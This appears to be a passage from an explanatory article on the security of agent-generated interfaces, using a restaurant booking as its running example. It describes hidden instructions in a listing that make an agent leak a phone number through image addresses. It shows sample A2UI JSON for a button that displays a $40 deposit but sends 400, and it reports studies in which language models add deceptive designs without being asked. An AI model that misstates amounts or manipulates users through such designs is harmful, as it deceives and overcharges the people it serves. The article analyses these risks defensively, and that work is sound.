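A host could also check each form for signs of an attack before drawing it. Uddin and Hajira (2026), in *AegisUI*, tested this with 4,000 artificial interface descriptions in a format similar to A2UI, covering bookings, shopping and three other areas. They made 1,000 malicious descriptions by altering copies of harmless ones. Some had extra fields for passwords or card details, some displayed internal records, and others had hidden actions or huge layouts. All 4,000 passed schema validation.

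The researchers reduced each description to 18 numbers, such as its depth, its number of components and how many sensitive words it contained. They then tested three detectors on 800 of the descriptions:

| Detector | What it learned from | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Labelled attacks and harmless forms | 148 | 3 |
| Autoencoder | Harmless forms only | 147 | 39 |
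| Isolation forest | Unlabelled mixture | 87 | Not needed to rank it last |

The isolation forest's reported precision implies 28 false alarms, so it did worse than the random forest on both counts.

Even the random forest missed 52 attacks in 200. Oversized layouts were the easiest to detect, and buttons with misleading labels were the hardest. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where a quarter of the descriptions were malicious. If one form in 1,000 were malicious, the random forest would raise about five false alarms per 1,000 forms and catch the one attack about three-quarters of the time.

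The test has another gap that matters for the listing at Lucia's. None of the ten component types in its forms is an image, so the results don't show whether a detector would catch a leak like EchoLeak. Uddin and Hajira also didn't test the detector against attackers who adapt. An attacker who knew that it counted words like "password" could choose different ones.

### Comparing the defences

The main defences protect against different parts of the attack:

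| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitising | Scripts hidden in the listing's text | Ordinary pictures and links, misleading wording |
| Network rules | Requests to unapproved servers | Approved servers that forward data, values returned to the agent |
| Isolation in an iframe | Scripts reading the host's page | Private data already inside the frame |
| Renderer review | Faults in components and decoders | Harmful requests that correct components carry out |

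A host that runs generated code needs isolation first, then strict network rules. Sanitising helps little, because removing every script would also remove the floor plan or the growing fern. An A2UI host depends more on reviewing the renderer, because its components run with the host's privileges. It needs network rules just as much. In a native phone app, developers have to build those rules into the code that loads pictures, because a browser's content security policy doesn't apply to native controls.

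Some Markdown software filters addresses when sanitising. For instance, markstream-vue blocks image addresses that omit the protocol, such as `//cdn.example.com/a.png`, because they can silently load outside resources. But a filter that checks only the form of an address can't detect an attacker's server if its address looks ordinary, so the host still needs a list of approved servers.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping untrusted text apart from private data before the model writes anything. Software can label outside text and tell the model not to follow commands in it, but this relies on the model obeying. The separation would be firmer if one model read the listings without access to the phone number and the booking system added the number later.

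A2UI still needs network rules even with that separation. The model could write a picture address that includes whatever is in the phone field, without receiving the number itself. Once the booking system filled in the field, the renderer would put the number into the address and request the picture.

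## A confirmation screen that misstates what it confirms

Network rules and a carefully reviewed renderer can keep a phone number from reaching an attacker, but they don't check whether a form is accurate. Here is part of an A2UI form for the table at Lucia's, where the deposit is $40:

```json
[
  { "id": "confirm_label", "component": "Text",
    "text": "Confirm and pay $40" },
  { "id": "confirm", "component": "Button", "child": "confirm_label",
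    "action": { "event": {
      "name": "confirm_booking",
      "userMessage": "Agreed to a $40 deposit",
      "context": { "partySize": 2, "deposit": 400 } } } }
]
```

A confirmation screen can show the user $40 while sending the agent 400. Both values can satisfy the schema, because one is valid text and the other is a valid number. In version 1.0 of A2UI, a button's label and its action are separate, and no rule requires them to agree. The booking example in the project's A2UI introduction puts the word "Confirm" in one component and `confirm_booking` in another.

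The agent also writes `userMessage`, a description of what the user did, which the renderer sends with the action. A host that kept only those descriptions would have a record of the user agreeing to $40. If the agent supplies an accessibility label, the renderer has to give screen readers that label instead of the visible text, so a blind user could hear "$40" from a button that displays "$400".

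Developers can prevent the simple version of this fault by storing the deposit once in the data model and binding both the label and the action to it. But the renderer looks up the action's values when the user presses the button, and the agent can change the data until then. If the agent replaced 40 with 400 as the user reached for the button, the label would change too, but perhaps too late for the user to notice.

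### After the button press

Even if the two numbers match, they don't guarantee what the agent will do next. Pressing the button sends the agent a message named `confirm_booking`, and software on the agent's server determines the response. It could charge $40, charge $400 or book the wrong night. If the agent already has the user's card details, the figure on the form doesn't limit the charge any more than a price quoted in a chat would.

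Executable code has the same problem. An MCP App could display $40 and send a tool call for $400, and the host's log of that call wouldn't show what was on the screen. With A2UI, though, the host receives the label and the action before it draws either, so it can compare them.

That comparison is difficult to automate. Uddin and Hajira attempted it as part of their work on detectors, which screened 800 forms for attacks. Their software counts buttons that pair a harmless label, such as "View invoice", with a risky action, such as `delete_account`, and divides by the number of components in the form. The forms averaged about 20 components, so one bad button in an average form gives a score of only about 0.05. The researchers think this dilution helps explain why misleading buttons were the hardest attacks to catch, and suggest examining components individually.

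Their measure would also miss the $400 deposit, since "pay" correctly describes the kind of action and only the amount is wrong. A simple rule that compares the numbers in a label with those in its action would catch this mismatch, but not an agent that sends matching numbers and then charges a different amount.

### Four kinds of unreliable author

The wrong figure might be accidental. Payment systems often count in cents, so a $40 deposit becomes 4000, and a model that converts it badly can be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. A catalog helps a lot if its payment button accepts a single amount and uses it for both the label and the action. A sandbox doesn't help, because a wrong amount isn't a forbidden operation. Code review helps when developers wrote the form in advance, since one test booking would probably expose the fault.

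Hidden instructions in the restaurant's listing could produce the same form. The catalog blocks scripts but not false wording or numbers, and a sandbox doesn't affect what a page displays. A reviewed template helps more because the model can change the values in it but not which value each label describes. If the deposit amount also comes directly from the booking system, the listing can't change it.

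These protections are weaker against a hostile remote agent, because whoever runs it also controls what happens after the user presses the button. The catalog and the sandbox still protect the rest of the host application, but neither they nor a review of the page's code can check what the server does with the request. Microsoft's recommended architecture for AG-UI treats the agent's server as trusted and the end user as untrusted, but a host that displays strangers' agents can't trust their servers.

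The last possibility is that the company operating the host or the service profits from steering the user. None of the three protections restrains a company that writes its own catalog, configures its own sandbox and reviews its own code. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), based on a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites, found suppliers selling ready-made deceptive features. One supplier advertised that its plugin would "create fake orders of the selected products" to suggest that other people were buying. An operator could put such a feature in a catalog, and every message that used it would pass validation. Outside reviewers could still check a catalog more easily than pages that differ for every user, because they could examine each component once.

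### Deceptive designs that nobody asked for

An operator may not need to build a deceptive component, because models add deceptive designs without being told to. In a 2025 study by Krauß and colleagues, 20 people used ChatGPT to make product overviews or checkout pages, and every page had at least one deceptive design. *SusBench* (2025) summarises this as models adding such designs unprompted and without warning the developer. Nobody had asked for deception, but the instructions were to make pages that would bring in more purchases or newsletter sign-ups.

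In *Deception at Scale*, a paper for the CHI conference in April 2026, Chen, Shen and colleagues tested this with more models and varied the instructions. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 to act as expert web developers and write the HTML and CSS for 15 common parts of a shopping site, such as a cart, a membership form and a search panel. Some prompts contained only this request, some added nine business goals, such as "Maximize sales and revenue", and some added seven usability principles, such as giving users clear feedback. Each model generated each component six times under each of the three instructions, for a total of 1,080 components.

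The models also had to explain their designs, including what would make the component appear and what users could do with it. Four annotators with backgrounds in interaction design then used both the component and the explanation to look for deceptive patterns from an established list. They counted a pattern only if at least two of them agreed. Their agreement was good, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

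Of the components, 55.8% had at least one deceptive design and 30.6% had two or more. The share with at least one ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it varied much more by type of component than by model. All 72 banners advertising deals had a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms, compared with only 5.6% of search panels.

The researchers then tried three other instructions on six of the component types, using only DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the share of components with at least one deceptive design:

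| Added instruction | 15 component types, four models | Six component types, two models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Business goals | 68.3% | Not reported |
| Usability principles | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | Not tested | 48.6% |
| Six rules defining deception | Not tested | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values | Not tested | 38.9% |

The increase under business goals is the clearest result, and the most worrying, because an ordinary company might put such goals in its instructions without intending to deceive anyone. The improvements in the right-hand column could be due to chance, and the drop under the human-values rules came entirely from Gemini, which went from 22 deceptive components out of 36 to 11. DeepSeek had 17 with or without those rules. Asking a model to remove deceptive patterns afterwards isn't dependable either. In an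 earlier study that the paper cites, GPT-4o removed code linked to potential deceptive patterns in 45% of cases, and sometimes added new ones.

The 55.8% figure is based on a definition that covers much milder things than a false price. Of the 1,061 instances the annotators found, 226 were colours chosen to influence the user, such as a red button that the model's output described as creating urgency. Another 114 were missing information, often a privacy policy that a real website might have put elsewhere on the page. The study compared the kinds of deceptive design that models and human designers use, but not how often they use them, so it can't show that models use it more often. All four models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

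Chen, Shen and colleagues tested free-form code, not catalogs. A2UI would prevent many of the colour tricks, since the host chooses the colours. It would do little about missing information or missing ways to cancel or undo an action. In 31 instances in the study, users couldn't undo an action, for example because a cart had no control for removing an item. An A2UI form without a Cancel button is still valid. The basic catalog also has prominent and borderless button styles, so a model could emphasise "Confirm" and make "Cancel" easy to overlook.

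### Whether a native look earns trust

When it introduced A2UI, Google said the host's control over styling helps ensure an agent's output "always feels native to your app". But if a restaurant's form has the same buttons and fonts as the assistant around it, the user may assume the assistant's developers checked the form.

No published experiment appears to have tested this worry directly by showing people the same remote agent's form in the host's style and in another style and measuring how far they trust each. Studies of related questions give mixed hints. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) asked people to rate how much parts of a medical avatar's screen contributed to their trust in it. The written version of the answer averaged 4.4, a typical hospital background 4.0 and the hospital's logo 3.5. But people's opinions about what influenced them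 are weaker evidence than a test that removes the logo for half of them.

Participants in *DuetUI* (2025) built interfaces with an agent and cared more about logical structure and usability than about appearance. One said that incorrect information had made their trust collapse, but that reaction protects users only if they notice the error. Uddin and Hajira cite older phishing research which found that people rely on surface cues and miss subtle inconsistencies, so they could miss a $400 deposit behind a familiar-looking button.

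So the worry is a plausible argument rather than a finding. It also applies to MCP Apps that copy the host's colours and fonts, though an A2UI agent gets the native look without any effort. It would be better to keep the native controls and take the most important decisions out of the agent's form than to give every remote agent a deliberately foreign style. With a foreign style, users would lose familiar controls and a dishonest agent could still mislead them.

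### Payment screens drawn by the host

The most useful change is for the host to draw payment and permission screens itself, using the same values that it will then act on. In A2UI, a button can call one of the host's own functions instead of sending an event to the agent. The host's developers could write a function called `requestPayment`, and the agent's button would call it:

```json
{ "id": "confirm", "component": "Button", "child": "confirm_label",
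  "action": { "functionCall": {
    "@call": "requestPayment",
    "args": { "payee": "lucias", "amount": 400,
              "currency": "USD" } } } }
```

The button's label may still read "Confirm and pay $40", but pressing it now opens the host's own screen, where the user can approve or decline paying Lucia's $400. If the user agrees, the host makes that payment and no other. The user can see an honest mistake before any money moves, and a hostile agent can't show one amount and charge another. The host should lock the values when it opens the screen so that a late update from the agent can't change them.

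This works only if the agent has no other way to take the money. If Lucia's already has the user's card on file, it can be charged without the host's screen. The host also can't confirm promises that somebody else has to keep. It can verify the amount and the payee, but not whether the restaurant will hold the table, so it should present the agent's description of the purchase as the agent's claim.

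limecloud, a small project drafting a standard for agent interfaces, has a similar principle: the interface layer must not become the authority on identity or permissions. The case for host-drawn screens rests on this kind of reasoning, and not yet on experiments with users.

Confirmation screens built by the host limit flexibility considerably, because its developers must build one for each kind of transaction. If six friends want to split a deposit, or the refund depends on how late they cancel, the agent has to fit the terms into an existing screen or wait for a new one. Each confirmation also gives users another screen to approve, and users who see too many may stop reading them. Hosts should therefore reserve these screens for payments, permissions and actions that are hard to reverse.

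An agent could also imitate the host's payment screen. GCVE's *User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information* describes a class of software weakness in which an interface obscures or falsifies important information or its source. For example, in Firefox for Android before version 144, a malicious page could draw a fake address bar when scrolling hid the real one. An A2UI agent could imitate the payment screen especially well because it builds with the host's real components. The host needs to put its payment screen somewhere that no agent can draw, such as a system dialog outside the conversation.

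### Labels that name the supplier

A label such as "Supplied by Lucia's" would show the user whose form it is. A2UI used to have fields for this. In version 0.9, a surface could carry an icon and a display name identifying the agent or tool behind it. The specification made the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, responsible for setting or checking these fields so that a malicious agent couldn't give itself a trusted service's name.

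A2UI 1.0 removed both fields when it dropped the theme setting, and the current specification has no replacement. Developers can still attach their own metadata to a surface, but renderers ignore any they don't recognise. To make labels dependable, a host should take the name from the verified connection to the agent and draw the label outside the agent's surface.

Not everyone will read the details on a confirmation screen. In *UI Remix* (2026), a design tool showed where its example interfaces came from, including the developer's name and the app's ratings. Seventeen of the 24 participants examined these details, while seven said the details had little influence on their decisions. The participants were choosing designs to copy, not paying a stranger, so the proportions may differ for a booking.

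People seem to want to know when software has changed what they see. When participants in a study described in *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* used rewritten shopping pages, some asked what had changed and how to go back. They all preferred the rewritten version, but only after learning that it was generated. The paper treats how to label such changes as an open design problem.

Labels restrict how a host can combine material. If an assistant merged a table booking at Lucia's, a taxi and a weather forecast into one compact card, no single name would be accurate. The host has to give each supplier its own area or label each part, and both take up space on a phone. A correct label also identifies only the author, so it doesn't prevent the real Lucia's from overcharging.

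### Fewer fields and smaller permissions

Hosts can also withhold controls from unfamiliar agents. A host could offer its own assistant the full A2UI catalog and a remote agent a smaller one without fields for passwords or card numbers. Users would then sign in or pay on the host's screen, and the host would report only success or failure to the agent.

Removing the password field isn't enough, because an agent can label an ordinary text field "Card number". The host would have to search labels for suspicious words, which an attacker can rephrase, or replace the general text field with specific ones for names, phone numbers and dates. Specific fields are safer, but Lucia's could no longer ask about allergies unless somebody had planned for that question. A reasonable compromise is for the host to allow free text with a permanent warning next to it that the answer goes to the restaurant.

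Some tools already support such restrictions. CrewAI's *A2UI Overview* describes an `allowed_components` option that limits which components an agent may use. CrewAI recommends it for shortening prompts and keeping output predictable, but the same list could serve as a security rule if the host rejects everything outside it. Only telling the agent to follow the list wouldn't stop a hostile agent. A2UI leaves such decisions to the host's developers, and its project page suggests that they build "trust ladders", which would let an agent do more as it earns trust.

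Limits on actions matter more than limits on components. The host might let the restaurant's agent request payments of up to $50, only to Lucia's and only once per booking. A request for $400 would fail before the user saw any screen. But a legitimate $160 deposit for a party of eight would also fail until somebody raised the limit. The host's developers would have to set limits for each agent and keep them up to date, which is manageable for ten restaurants but not for every business a user might ask about. Default limits by type of business would reduce that work, but the host would refuse more requests.

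All these remedies assume that the host is honest. If the company running the host is steering the user, someone else has to provide the check. For payments, a bank can do this by showing the amount and the payee in its own app before it releases the money. For subtler steering, such as a membership that is easy to join and hard to leave, users depend on the law. Chen, Shen and colleagues note that California's privacy law bans the use of deceptive designs to obtain consent, and that the European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits online interfaces that deceive or unduly nudge their users.
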